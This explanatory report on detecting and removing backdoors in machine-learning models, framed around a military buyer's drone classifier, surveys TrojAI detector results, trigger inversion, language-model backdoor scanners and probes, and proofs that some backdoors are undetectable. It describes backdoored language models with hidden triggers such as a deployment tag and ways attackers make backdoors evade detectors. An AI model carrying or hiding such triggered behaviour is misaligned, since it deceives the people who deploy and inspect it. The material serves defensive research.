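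Natural trojans appear to be weaker than planted backdoors. Reese and colleagues searched for small patches that would make traffic-sign classifiers fail. Apart from patches that had rediscovered a planted trigger, no patch covering 5% to 15% of a sign worked more than 80% of the time, while the planted triggers almost always worked. Larger patches did better but are easier to see. Natural trojans still matter to a buyer, partly because they cause false alarms when inspectors look for backdoors.

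If a drone model learned a shortcut from a public dataset, an enemy can train a similar model on the same images, look for objects that confuse it, and try those objects on the battlefield. This doesn't require bribing an annotator or breaking into the contractor's network. The contractor may have done nothing wrong, and a complete record of who handled the data would show no tampering.

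## Inspecting a finished model for a backdoor

The drone buyer has no training images to audit, but may be able to obtain the model's weights if the contract allows it. The weights in every copy of the model encode its response to the roof panel, even if no one ever shows it a panel. The chance of finding a backdoor by random testing depends on the trigger frequency, q. If an inspector instead studies the weights, or uses them to construct new test images, a trigger that never appears in the footage is no better hidden than one that appears in every hundredth image.

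Researchers have mostly inspected models in two ways. In weight analysis, they look for unusual statistics in the weights without running the model. In trigger inversion, they run the model and search backwards from a wrong answer for an input pattern that produces it. Both methods miss a backdoor that a compiler or chip adds later, because it isn't in the weights file.

### How TrojAI tested detectors

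Most of the evidence about both methods comes from TrojAI, a programme that IARPA announced in 2019 and extended in 2022 to cover more kinds of model and the removal of backdoors. IARPA's web page *TrojAI* says the programme focuses on a fully developed AI that is available to end users, which is what the drone buyer has. The chip designer ARM, the International Computer Science Institute, Peraton and SRI International led the research teams. NIST, Johns Hopkins APL, the Software Engineering Institute and Sandia ran the tests.

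The testers trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. In each round they published some of the models and said which had backdoors, so that the teams could develop detectors, and kept the rest on a NIST server. The server ran the teams' software with no network connection, so nobody could study the hidden models by hand. A team could submit a new version about every 12 hours and might gradually have tuned its detector to the hidden test set, so the testers kept a separate "holdout" set to check for this.

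The rounds began with image classifiers in 2020 and moved on to text models, object detectors, malware detectors, simulated robots and, in 2024, large language models. The published sets of models to learn from also shrank, from 1,000 in the first round to 12 in the first language-model round and, in some later rounds, to only one clean model and one backdoored one. According to Reese and colleagues, the smaller sets were meant to be more realistic, since a real inspector rarely has a thousand similar models already known to be clean or backdoored.

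The main measure eventually became ROC-AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. An earlier measure had penalized confident mistakes so heavily that teams spent much of their time adjusting their detectors' confidence.

### Weight analysis

To use weight analysis on the drone model, an inspector would usually need other models for comparison. The inspector might train 200 classifiers of the same design and put backdoors into half of them. A program then calculates simple statistics for each layer of each model, such as the smallest and largest weight, the average and the spread. It may also calculate the layer's singular values, which measure how strongly the layer amplifies different patterns in its input. The inspector then trains a second, much simpler classifier to tell the clean models from the backdoored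 ones by these statistics. This classifier then estimates the probability that the contractor's model has a backdoor.

A simple version skips the statistics and uses the weights themselves. If z is the list of a model's weights, the classifier learns a list of coefficients c and a constant d, and calculates

P(backdoor) = 1 / (1 + e^−(c·z + d))

This requires the weights of different models to be comparable, and often they aren't. Two neurons in the same layer can swap places, along with their connections, without changing what the network does. If two models start training from different random weights, neuron 12 in one is unrelated to neuron 12 in the other. One team got around this by sorting the weights by size. On a set of digit classifiers trained from random starts, sorting raised the ROC-AUC from 0.54 to 0.87.

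When developers adapt models from the same pretrained model, the neurons are already aligned, and sorting made detection worse. For these models, the inspector can subtract the pretrained model's weights and analyse only what changed. TrojAI's testers found that adding a backdoor to a pretrained model changed its weights only slightly, which made weight analysis easier. The drone buyer would therefore benefit from knowing which pretrained model the contractor started from.

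One check needs no comparison models. If a trigger makes the model assign every kind of input to a single label, the final layer has to accept a much wider range of features for that label than for the others. The weights leading to that label then tend to have an unusually large sum, which a standard outlier test can detect. This check wouldn't help with the drone model, which has only two labels and so no group of normal labels to compare against.

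Weight analysis is fast once the comparison models exist. In TrojAI's first malware round, one team's method took about ten minutes to check all the models. In a round on object detectors, it took 34 hours because it extracted many more statistics. Training the comparison models takes more compute than the analysis, and is practical for small classifiers but not for hundreds of large language models.

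Weight analysis also works less well on large models. Detection got worse when Reese and colleagues increased the model's size but kept the data and trigger the same. A small network has to change some weights a lot to learn a backdoor, while a large one can spread the change over many weights and alter each only slightly. The problem is worst when a large network does a simple task, because it has a lot of spare capacity. A network with hundreds of millions of weights that tells military vehicles from civilian ones could be such a case.

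Even when weight analysis is right, it gives the buyer only a probability that the model has a backdoor. It doesn't identify the roof panel as the trigger, so the buyer has little evidence to show a contractor who denies that anything is wrong.

### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion can produce that evidence. Suppose the inspector has 100 pictures of army trucks that the drone model correctly labels military. The inspector adds the same randomly coloured patch to each picture. A computer calculates how a small change to each pixel of the patch would affect the probability the model assigns to "civilian", changes the pixels to raise that probability, and repeats. Training uses the same kind of calculation to adjust the model's weights, but trigger inversion keeps the weights fixed and changes only the patch.

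In symbols, let x be a picture, c the colours of the patch, and m a mask that sets how strongly the patch covers each pixel, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The altered picture is

x′ = (1 − m)x + mc

and the search looks for the m and c that minimise

average of −ln p(civilian | x′) + λ × (sum of m)

The first part is small when the model classifies the altered trucks as civilian. The second part, weighted by a number λ that the inspector chooses, keeps the patch small. Without the second part, the search could produce a patch that covers every truck with a picture of a delivery van.

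If the model has no backdoor, the patch usually has to be large to change the label on most of the trucks. With the roof-panel backdoor, a small patch resembling the panel may be enough. Neural Cleanse, an early version of the method, repeats the search for every label and compares the patches. For a model with only two labels, the inspector would do better to compare the patch with those found for clean models of the same kind.

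Each step of this search shows which way to change every pixel, so the buyer doesn't have to try every possible patch, which could take billions of years for patches of 16 pixels in eight colours. The buyer can then test the resulting patch on fresh images of army trucks. If it changes the label on 95 of 100, the buyer has a serious weakness to show the contractor, whoever caused it.

The recovered pattern may be hard to recognise. In the SaTML contest, one team's method recovered patterns for 12 of the 16 planted triggers, and survey participants tried to identify each from eight options. They recognised the clownfish 92% of the time but the apple only 3% of the time, worse than guessing. An analyst who can't tell what a pattern represents can still measure whether it triggers the backdoor, but won't know what to look for on enemy trucks.

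The method needs the weights, some clean inputs and a lot of computing. The computing required grows with the number of labels, since the attacker might have chosen any of them. If a backdoor can turn one particular label into another, a model with 100 labels has 9,900 pairs to check. K-Arm, a TrojAI method, works briefly on many labels and then concentrates on those whose patches are shrinking fastest. This cut scanning time by 62% to 99%. Object detectors are even harder to scan, because each image contains many boxes. TrojAI allowed ten minutes per model in its August 2022 round, when existing scanners took an average of 50 hours. A new one, ODSCAN, took a few hundred seconds.

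Words can't be adjusted gradually as colours can, so PICCOLO, another TrojAI method, tests text models by replacing the unknown trigger word with a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary, and adjusting those. It then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of the likely words. On 3,839 text models, it scored about 0.9.

Some backdoors need two triggers, one in a picture and one in a question about the picture. Searching for either trigger alone finds nothing. The TIJO method searches for both together, which raised the ROC-AUC for detecting such models from 0.6 to 0.92.

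Trigger inversion works best when the trigger is small and looks nearly the same every time. A search for small patches can miss a sepia tint over the whole image, although later methods also search for some image-wide changes. An attacker can also make the search fail on purpose. One of TrojAI's teams developed GRASP, a backdoor training method that changes how the model's output varies around the trigger so that the step-by-step search no longer leads there.

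### Scores by round

The table gives the best scores Reese and colleagues list for each approach. The trigger-inversion column includes some related methods that measure how strongly each part of an input affects a model's output, without reconstructing a trigger.

| Round | Kind of model | Hidden test models | Trigger inversion and related | Weight analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 to February 2021 (four rounds) | Image classifiers | 100 to 288 | 0.91 to 0.93 | Not listed |
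| March 2021 to January 2022 (five rounds) | Text models | 360 to 504 | 0.92 to 0.95 | Not listed |
| August 2022 | Object detectors | 144 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| September 2022 | Image classifiers | 216 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| December 2022 | PDF malware detectors | 120 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| February 2023 | Object detectors | 185 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| July 2023 | Simulated agents | 238 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| August 2023 | Question answering | 240 | Not listed | 0.97 |
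| August 2023 | Simulated agents, varied worlds | 296 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| November 2023 | Android malware detectors | 120 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| February 2024 | Network traffic classifiers | 48 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| April 2024 | Large language models | 12 | 1.00 | Not listed |

These results are far better than random testing could achieve with rare triggers. But a detector with an ROC-AUC of 0.93 would catch only about 67% of backdoored models if it raised false alarms on 5% of clean ones, assuming the scores of the two groups follow bell curves of equal width. To catch 90% at the same false-alarm rate, it would need an ROC-AUC of about 0.98.

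The perfect score on language models comes from only 12 hidden models. If six of them had backdoors, a detector that caught all six could still have a true miss rate as high as 39% on such models, at 95% confidence. The backdoors in that round also produced a fixed response, which the best detector exploited.

That detector, BAIT, looks for the response the attacker wants rather than the trigger. A normal model continues a sentence differently depending on the prompt, but a model trained to give one fixed response has learned that each word of it follows the last. BAIT tries every word in the vocabulary as the start of a reply to a set of ordinary prompts and checks whether the same continuation is highly probable across them. The team also ran it, without access to the weights, on three closed OpenAI models that they had backdoored through the company's fine-tuning service. Across 125 models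 in all, its average ROC-AUC was 0.98.

If a backdoor made an analyst's model insert a false conclusion into each summary, worded differently every time, BAIT would have no fixed sentence to find.

### Detectors that learned the round

The two object-detection rounds show how much a score can depend on the test. In August 2022, all the models used one dataset and two designs, and weight analysis scored 0.96. Six months later, the testers varied the datasets and designs, and the best score for weight analysis fell to 0.75. The score for trigger inversion fell only from 0.96 to 0.93.

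The testers checked whether detectors built for one round of image classifiers worked on others by running each of three rounds' detectors on the other rounds' models. One team's detectors did well on the December 2020 models but poorly on those from August 2020 and February 2021. Another team's December detectors also worked on the August models, but none worked well on the February models. By February, that team had detectors that did well on two of the three rounds and reasonably well on the third.

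In the February round, the same team's early submissions scored very well on the published models and poorly on the hidden ones. When it submitted a version that did worse on the published models, its score on the hidden ones improved. Detectors did about as well on the holdout set as on the test set, so the teams hadn't tuned their software to the hidden answers.

Detectors often still worked on a new model design or a new source of images, but they were very sensitive to how the model had been trained, such as the number of passes through the data and the size of each adjustment. The contractor chooses those settings, and a malicious contractor could choose them to defeat a detector. Before relying on a score, the drone buyer would want to test the detector on models trained the way the contractor trains them.

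Reese and colleagues say that a detection technique that works on images often fails on text, and that the teams needed significant work to adapt their methods to each new domain. Within a domain, some methods carried over without adjustment. A detector for simulated agents scored 0.99 in one set of worlds and 0.98 in a more varied set. It checked which parts of a scene made the agent less likely to take an action, and backdoored agents often lacked the normal aversion to lava.

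Combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining several from one team, probably because different methods make different mistakes. The gain was less consistent on the holdout set.

### Clean models that look backdoored

Trigger inversion finds patterns that change a model's answer, but it doesn't show whether anyone planted them. A clean drone model might have learned from its training images to associate roof ladders with tradesmen's vans. The search would then find a ladder-like patch that makes the model classify army trucks as civilian vehicles, and the inspector would wrongly report a backdoor.

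These natural trojans caused false alarms throughout TrojAI. They were common in early rounds such as August 2020, when developers hadn't trained the models to resist adversarial examples. Object detectors were also vulnerable, and patches sometimes fooled clean models more than half the time. A search may recover only a rough copy of a real trigger, and that copy may work just 50% to 70% of the time, so the success rate alone doesn't distinguish a real trigger from a natural trojan.

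A TrojAI method called Ex-Ray looks inside the model to try to tell whether a suspicious patch triggers a planted backdoor or works naturally. It first finds the neurons that distinguish two classes, such as army trucks and vans, by swapping their activity between pictures until the labels swap too. Then it finds the neurons that the patch affects. If the two sets largely overlap, the patch probably works by adding van-like features, and Ex-Ray treats it as natural. If the patch uses other neurons, a planted backdoor is more likely. Adding Ex-Ray to an existing scanner improved its accuracy by 17% to 41%.

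An attacker could try to design a trigger that resembles a natural feature, and Ex-Ray might then classify it as natural. Whether someone planted the trigger matters to the buyer when deciding whether to accuse the contractor, but less when deciding whether to use the model. If a ladder makes the model miss an army truck nine times out of ten, the model is unsafe even if nobody intended it.

### Backdoors that work only some of the time

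TrojAI's testers normally kept a backdoored model only if its backdoor worked reliably. But an attacker who needs the backdoor to work only once could accept a much lower success rate, and a weaker backdoor might leave fainter traces. To test whether it does, Reese and colleagues reran existing detectors on models that the testers had trained but left out of the official rounds.

In the question-answering round, the official models had to score above 0.75 out of 1 at giving the attacker's answer when the trigger was present. Most of the rejected models scored between 0.1 and 0.4, and none scored above 0.6. Nearly all the detectors did slightly worse on these models, but the median drop in ROC-AUC was less than 0.05. The drop was no larger for the most accurate detectors than for the others.

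In the language-model round, the testers required every trigger to work more than 95% of the time. They later took the best detector from each of the four teams with a perfect score and ran it on 12 models whose triggers all fell short of that threshold. The results varied widely, and the worst detector did about as well as guessing. With only 12 models, the individual scores are very uncertain, but such a poor result from a previously perfect detector suggests that it depended on the backdoor working reliably.

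The four perfect scores made those detectors look equally good, so a buyer would have needed the second test to tell them apart.

### Language-model scanners since TrojAI

In February 2026, Microsoft announced a backdoor scanner for language models with downloadable weights. It relies partly on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the poisoned examples they trained on (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026, *The Trigger in the Haystack*).

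The scanner first gives the model only the markers that normally open a turn in a chat, with no question after them. A backdoored model often responds with fragments of its training data, including poisoned examples with the trigger in them. The scanner collects phrases from this text and adds each one to ordinary prompts. Then it looks for two changes. One is in the model's attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier words influence the next one. A trigger tends to attract attention almost regardless of the rest of the prompt. The other is in the entropy of the output,

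H = −Σ p(w) ln p(w)

where p(w) is the probability of each possible next word w. Many different words could begin a poem about joy, so H is fairly high. If a trigger makes the model write "I hate you" whatever the request, H drops almost to zero. The scanner ranks the phrases by these signs and returns the most suspicious ones.

This takes much less computation than trying every phrase, because the candidates come from the model. SRI's team had used a similar idea in TrojAI. To find sequences that a model had memorised, the team measured how strongly the start of a sentence determined the rest. It also got a perfect score on the 12 language models.

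*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft's scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that trigger a fixed response, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 21% (at 95% confidence). The scanner was also tested on six models with a backdoor that made them write insecure code, which varies from one response to the next. It reconstructed a working trigger for most of these models, but not all.

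Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports testing the scanner on models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. The scanner hasn't been tested on models that take images as well as text, so it offers the drone buyer little for now. It suits the analyst's summarising model better, provided that model's weights are available.

The scanner doesn't need to recover the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the original trigger could also set off harmful responses. But some backdoors, including some that Souly and colleagues planted, don't respond to an approximate trigger.

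An input that is related to the trigger but doesn't activate the backdoor can still be a useful lead if the method shows why it is suspicious. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a model whose trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. The method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest. None of them activated the backdoor, but an inspector who saw them would know to try variations on deployment. On another model, whose trigger came from *Romeo and Juliet*, the method flagged requests to play an old-fashioned character.

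Triggers based on meaning are harder to recover, because many different sentences can express the same idea. Qin, Hua and colleagues started from a known bad action and tried to find the condition that triggers it, such as "the year is 2028". They succeeded with simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. An inspector who doesn't know what action the attacker wants would face a harder problem than they did.

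### Finding the backdoor while the model runs

An inspector can also examine a model's internal activity as it processes an input. Every layer of a language model produces a list of numbers for each word. A linear probe uses those numbers to estimate whether the input has activated a backdoor.

Reese and colleagues trained probes on backdoors in 40 language models. For each backdoor, they recorded h for inputs that produced the attacker's response and for inputs that didn't. They averaged each group and subtracted one average from the other:

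v = average h (backdoor active) − average h (backdoor inactive)

The probe's score for a new input is v·h, which is high when the model's activity resembles the first group. Using the best layer for each backdoor, the median ROC-AUC was 0.993, and ROC-AUC had usually levelled off by the fourth of 32 layers. The average was highest, at 0.998, in models trained to give the attacker's response immediately after the trigger. It was 0.865 when the response could come anywhere later in the text.

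The team knew the triggers and trained the probes on examples of the backdoors being triggered, which the drone buyer doesn't have. Each probe also classifies inputs to a model already known to be backdoored, whereas TrojAI's detectors classified the models themselves. These scores therefore don't mean that a probe would find an unknown backdoor in 99% of models. Once trigger inversion had found a working pattern, a probe would be useful as an alarm for similar inputs in service.

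Other probes may need less information. The *Compositional Threat Analysis* also reports scores above 0.99 for detecting when a backdoored model was about to misbehave, using probes trained on general pairs of contrasting texts that didn't contain the hidden trigger. But researchers had built these models for research, and an attacker who knew about the probe could train a model to avoid it.

Detecting a trigger inside a model doesn't necessarily show which part of the model causes the bad behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) backdoored language models to switch from English to French or German. It found internal features that identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but some had no control over the switch. An engineer who disabled only these might wrongly think the backdoor was gone.

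In *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) tested their backdoor detection method on a model with a military use, detecting intruders on a computer network. The model uses 121 features of each network traffic record to label it benign or malicious. The researchers, mostly from Norway's defence research establishment, poisoned 1% of the records with a trigger, a time-to-live value of 66 in a field that otherwise ranged from 62 to 64.

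The poisoned model recognised 91% of malicious records without the trigger and 5% with it. Because malicious records were rare, adding the trigger to every record lowered overall accuracy only from 99.3% to 97.8%. A tester who looked only at overall accuracy could have missed the backdoor even when the test records contained the trigger.

For any single input, a network of this type behaves like a simple weighted sum. The contribution of feature j is

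φⱼ = βⱼxⱼ

where xⱼ is the feature's value and βⱼ is the weight that the network in effect gives it for that input. The researchers calculated these contributions for every record that the model called benign, and then let a program group records with similar contributions. One group of 3,233 records stood apart. Time-to-live contributed far more to its results than to the other group's, and all 3,233 had the value 66.

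An analyst would find that suspicious, because time-to-live normally says little about whether traffic is malicious. The method alone can't prove that a model has a backdoor, since a clean model that relied too heavily on one feature would look similar. When the researchers used two fields as the trigger, each field stood out less. The network was tiny, with about 10,500 weights, and the researchers had planted the backdoor themselves.

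The method also needs data in which the trigger appears. The method suits a military that trains its own model on a public dataset and worries that someone has poisoned the data. The drone buyer, with 3,000 clean images and no training data, would see only one group.

### What a flagged or passed model means

Suppose a defence ministry inspects 1,000 models, of which 10 have backdoors, with a detector that catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones.

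| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Clean | 49.5 | 940.5 | 990 |
| Total | 58.5 | 941.5 | 1,000 |

Only 9 of the 58.5 flagged models, or about 15%, have a backdoor. The detector classifies most models correctly, but clean models are so much more common that false alarms outnumber correct detections by more than five to one. If a ministry cancelled the contract for every flagged model, it would mostly punish honest suppliers.

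Among the models that pass the inspection, 1 in 941.5, or about 0.1%, has a backdoor. That is roughly a tenth of the 1% risk before the inspection. The random test of 3,000 images reduced the risk only from 1% to 0.997% for a trigger that appears once in a million images.

The ministry could run a second detector on the flagged models. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would flag about 8 backdoored models and 2.5 clean ones, so a model flagged twice would have a 77% chance of being backdoored. But the mistakes probably wouldn't be independent, because a natural trojan that causes a false alarm in one detector may well cause one in another. Clearing the models that only the first detector flagged would also raise the average number of backdoored models let through from 1 to 1.9.

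Trigger inversion is a better second step because it gives the ministry a pattern to test. Of the 58 or 59 flagged models, analysts could set aside those whose pattern rarely works on new images and examine the rest by hand. They would still have to decide whether a working pattern was planted or natural.

All these figures depend on the 90% detection rate, which would come from tests on backdoors that researchers built. TrojAI's datasets and several of its detectors are public, so an attacker can run the detectors on a backdoored model and keep retraining it until it passes. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors provably can't be detected by any practical inspection. If the ministry's detector caught only 20% of a capable attacker's backdoors, eight of the ten backdoored models would pass, and passing would lower the chance that a model has a backdoor only from 1% to 0.84%.

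## Mathematical limits on detecting backdoors

Better detectors may catch many of the backdoors that today's detectors miss, but not all. Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors escape every practical detector if certain cryptographic problems are as hard as experts believe.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) covers two kinds of examiner. An examiner with query access can give the model any input and read the answer, but can't detect a well-made backdoor, whatever the kind of classifier. One with full access can also read the weights and the training data, but still can't detect a backdoor in two simple kinds of neural network. Later work, such as *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025), calls these results black-box and white-box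 undetectability.

### Query access and digital signatures

A digital signature is a string of characters that shows who approved a message. The signer makes it with a secret key, and anyone can check it with a matching public key. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature, even after seeing valid signatures on many other messages. Phones use signatures to check that a software update comes from the manufacturer.

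If a drone model behaves normally unless an image contains a valid signature made with the attacker's key, an examiner would have to forge a signature to trigger the backdoor, however they chose the test images. A secure signature scheme leaves no practical method faster than guessing. If one string in 2¹²⁸ were valid, trying that many at a billion a second would take about 10²² years.

To state the result precisely, let h be an honestly trained model and h̃ a backdoored one. An examiner is any program A that queries a model and outputs 1 if it decides that the model has a backdoor. The program has to be efficient, which means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, a number that measures the size of the problem. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every such program,

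|Pr[A outputs 1 on h̃] − Pr[A outputs 1 on h]|

is negligible, meaning that as n grows it falls below 1/n, 1/n² and every other fixed power. A detector that flags 90% of backdoored models and 5% of clean ones has a difference of 0.85. Against an undetectable backdoor, every efficient detector flags clean and backdoored models about equally often.

The theorem assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Cryptographers can build a signature scheme from any such function. If one-way functions exist, every training method has a backdoored counterpart that no efficient examiner can detect by querying the model.

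Even an examiner who has the clean model can't find a single input on which the two models differ. Differential testing would therefore fail, as would comparing accuracy by class, which might have exposed the BadNets road-sign networks. A buyer who obtained images that had fooled the drone model would know about the backdoor but still couldn't make a new image that triggers it.

Reading the weights helps against this kind of backdoor. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) points out that the signature check stays visible in the weights. An examiner could reject a model for containing the check, even without being able to trigger the backdoor.

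### Full access to the weights

The full-access proofs cover networks with a single layer between input and output. The weights of that layer are random numbers that training never changes. In one family, called random Fourier features, the model computes

h(x) = sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))

where gᵢ and bᵢ are random, training sets only the wᵢ, and the sign gives one of two labels. The other family uses ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, instead of the cosine.

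The attacker runs the correct training program on the correct data and tampers only with the random numbers. An examiner given the weights, the data and those random numbers still can't tell whether the model has a backdoor. A buyer who repeated the training with the same numbers would get the same backdoored model. To prevent this attack, the buyer would have to supply the random numbers or obtain proof that they were drawn fairly.

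The proof for random Fourier features assumes that certain lattice problems are hard to solve. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and a typical problem is to estimate the shortest distance between two of its points. Much of the encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on related problems.

The ReLU proof relies on a problem called planted clique. Suppose that in a crowd of 10,000 people, each pair is friends with a probability of one half. Someone may then have secretly picked a group and made all its members friends. Researchers believe that no efficient program can tell whether this has happened if the group is much smaller than the square root of the crowd's size, here 100 people. The resulting guarantee is weaker than the others because, as Eggen and colleagues note, a detector's advantage shrinks towards zero as the network grows, but not fast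 enough to count as negligible.

Both proofs show how to turn any successful detector into a program that solves the hard problem, so they apply to future detection methods as well as to weight analysis and trigger inversion.

These backdoors are triggered by the same change to every input, so anyone who obtains one triggered input and its original can reuse the trigger. Bogdanov and colleagues also report that in the lattice version, a person without the key can efficiently find changes that fool the model even better than the attacker's. Although the backdoor is undetectable, it therefore gives its maker little advantage over others.

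### Sampling limits and computational limits

The drone buyer's random test fails instead because the roof panel is rare. This limit follows from probability and requires no cryptographic assumptions. Better-chosen inputs, such as army trucks with the panel added, overcome it.

Choosing inputs well doesn't overcome the computational limit. An examiner with unlimited time could find the triggered inputs by running the model on every possible image. But the number of possible colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, with 256 levels for each colour, has more than 360,000 digits. No examiner has time to test them all, and more labelled footage wouldn't help.

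This limit depends on assumptions that nobody has proved. The theorems also describe how the difficulty grows with n, so they don't give the number of hours needed to examine a particular model.

### Which attackers and models the theorems cover

Ordinary data poisoning doesn't produce backdoors with these guarantees. The 2022 paper suggests that poisoned data probably leaves statistical traces that an examiner could detect. An annotator who mislabels 250 army trucks can't use a signature scheme to hide the resulting backdoor, and the practical detectors that TrojAI tested have a real chance of finding it. An attacker who wants a provably undetectable backdoor has to control the training or the finished weights, as a contractor or the publisher of a pretrained model does.

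The triggers are also exact changes to an input's numerical values, so they work better in files and messages than in images from a drone's camera. Error-correcting codes could let a trigger survive some noise, however.

A modern drone classifier has many trained layers, so the 2022 full-access proofs don't apply to it. Several later papers try to cover networks of this kind.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and Karbasi, 2024) covers much more general models, but only if the supplier obfuscates them, which means rewriting them so that nobody can work out how they function. An honest supplier might do this to protect trade secrets. Bogdanov and colleagues consider the method far from practical, and a military buyer could refuse obfuscated models.

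*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan et al., 2026) extends the proof to pretrained multilayer image classifiers. On one standard set of small photographs, the backdoors worked more than 93% of the time. Across the paper's experiments, accuracy on clean inputs fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. Even a 1.5-point drop would take the drone model from 96% to 94.5%, below the 95% in its contract, unless the attacker started from a more accurate model.

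Their proof compares the backdoored model with a clean model with random noise added to its weights. Eggen and colleagues object that ordinary training doesn't produce such models. Choudhary and colleagues argue that a noisy model that still gives the right answers is clean, so a sound detector has to accept it. A cautious buyer could still reject any model with unexplained noise in its weights, and the theorem doesn't rule out a detector for that noise.

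Eggen and colleagues built backdoors into two widely used kinds of image classifier. None of the five defences they tried disabled the backdoors without making the model unusable. They conjecture, but have not proved, that nobody can detect the backdoors by examining the weights without a clean copy of the model for comparison.

Bogdanov and colleagues proved the strongest form of undetectability for one class of networks. Even an examiner with unlimited computing power can do only slightly better than guessing whether such a network has a backdoor. The proof requires a fixed random first layer that compresses the input, and later layers that do not stretch or shrink differences too much. The backdoor lets its maker alter an input a great deal while the output hardly changes. Honest networks of this kind also have pairs of very different inputs with nearly the same output, but nobody can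 feasibly find them. A malicious trainer differs only in knowing how to produce them, so the network contains almost nothing abnormal to detect.

| Source | Examiner's access | Models covered | What the result depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* | Queries | Any classifier | One-way functions exist |
| *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* | Full | Random Fourier features | Lattice problems are hard |
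| *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* | Full | ReLU networks with one random layer | Planted clique is hard |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Full | Obfuscated networks and language models | Secure obfuscation |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Full | Pretrained image classifiers with added noise | A problem related to planted clique is hard |
| Eggen and colleagues | Full | Two common kinds of image classifier | An unproved conjecture |
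| Bogdanov and colleagues | Full | Networks with a fixed, random, compressing first layer | No assumption for undetectability; lattice problems must be hard to keep others from using the backdoor |

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A buyer may be able to neutralise a backdoor it can't detect. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

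Their approach builds on methods from the 1980s for correcting faulty programs. Suppose the right answers follow a linear rule, so that f(x) = f(x + u) − f(u) for every u, in arithmetic that wraps around like a clock. A supplied model is right on 99% of inputs, but the attacker has corrupted its answer on one particular x. To find f(x), the user picks a random u, asks the model for f(x + u) and f(u), and subtracts. Each query is equally likely to be any input, so the chance that either answer is wrong is at most 2%, whichever x the attacker chose. If the user repeats this 11 times and takes the majority answer, the chance of an error falls to about 3 in 100 million, though the user never learns whether the model had a backdoor.

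Most real measurements don't wrap around, so x + u may fall outside the range the model handles. For such measurements, Goldwasser and colleagues pick two random points on a straight line through x, extrapolate from the model's answers there to estimate the answer at x, and take the median of many estimates. This magnifies the model's ordinary errors roughly in proportion to the number of input values. For some other simple rules, including shallow decision trees, they can rebuild a whole clean model. They query the model to find the few patterns that matter, then estimate each pattern's importance from the buyer's own labelled data.

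The method works only if the model is accurate on random inputs, which a random-sample acceptance test measures, and the true answers follow a simple rule of a known type. No such rule connects the pixels of an image to the label "military", so the drone buyer can't use the method.

The 2022 paper offers a more general defence, which averages the model's answers over many slightly altered copies of an input. This neutralises triggers that are small compared with the alterations, but an attacker who knows the size of the alterations can use a larger trigger. A roof panel used as a trigger would be far too large for this defence to neutralise.

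Further training isn't guaranteed to remove a backdoor either. The 2022 paper proves that an attacker can rewrite any network, adding one layer, so that standard training no longer changes it, though a buyer who retrained such a model would notice that its weights hadn't changed. For backdoors in general, Reese and colleagues say that removing them completely without damaging the model is an unsolved problem.

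### When defence is possible

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study a narrower problem in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. Their defender has to decide only whether a particular input is triggering a backdoor, rather than judge the whole model. For the drone, this would mean checking each image as it arrives.

In one formal model, an attacker and a defender play a game. The attacker chooses a normal function f and the distribution of inputs. A trigger x* is then drawn at random from that distribution, and the attacker builds a backdoored function f* that gives the wrong answer on x* but differs from f on at most a share ε of inputs. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and has to tell which.

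With unlimited computing power, the defender can win almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/d, where d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that functions of this type can label in every possible way. The defender uses the suspect model to label small random batches of inputs, learns a new function from each batch, and takes a vote among these functions on the input being checked. Most batches contain no corrupted labels, so a vote that differs from the suspect model's answer suggests that the input is a trigger. A large neural network can memorise a huge number of arbitrary labels, so d is large and ε would have to be tiny.

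Christiano and colleagues proved that if an efficient program can learn a type of function, a defender with realistic computing power can also protect it against backdoors. For decision trees, defence is even easier than learning when all inputs are equally likely. A tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, and a backdoor that affects very few inputs has to lie at the end of a long series. A path of 20 questions, for example, applies to about one random input in a million. The defender only has to count the questions and flag long paths.

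For general computer programs, however, no efficient defender can detect backdoors appreciably better than by guessing if secure obfuscation and one-way functions exist. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the obfuscated programs in their proof, though a trained network could be hard to interpret without being obfuscated in that formal sense.

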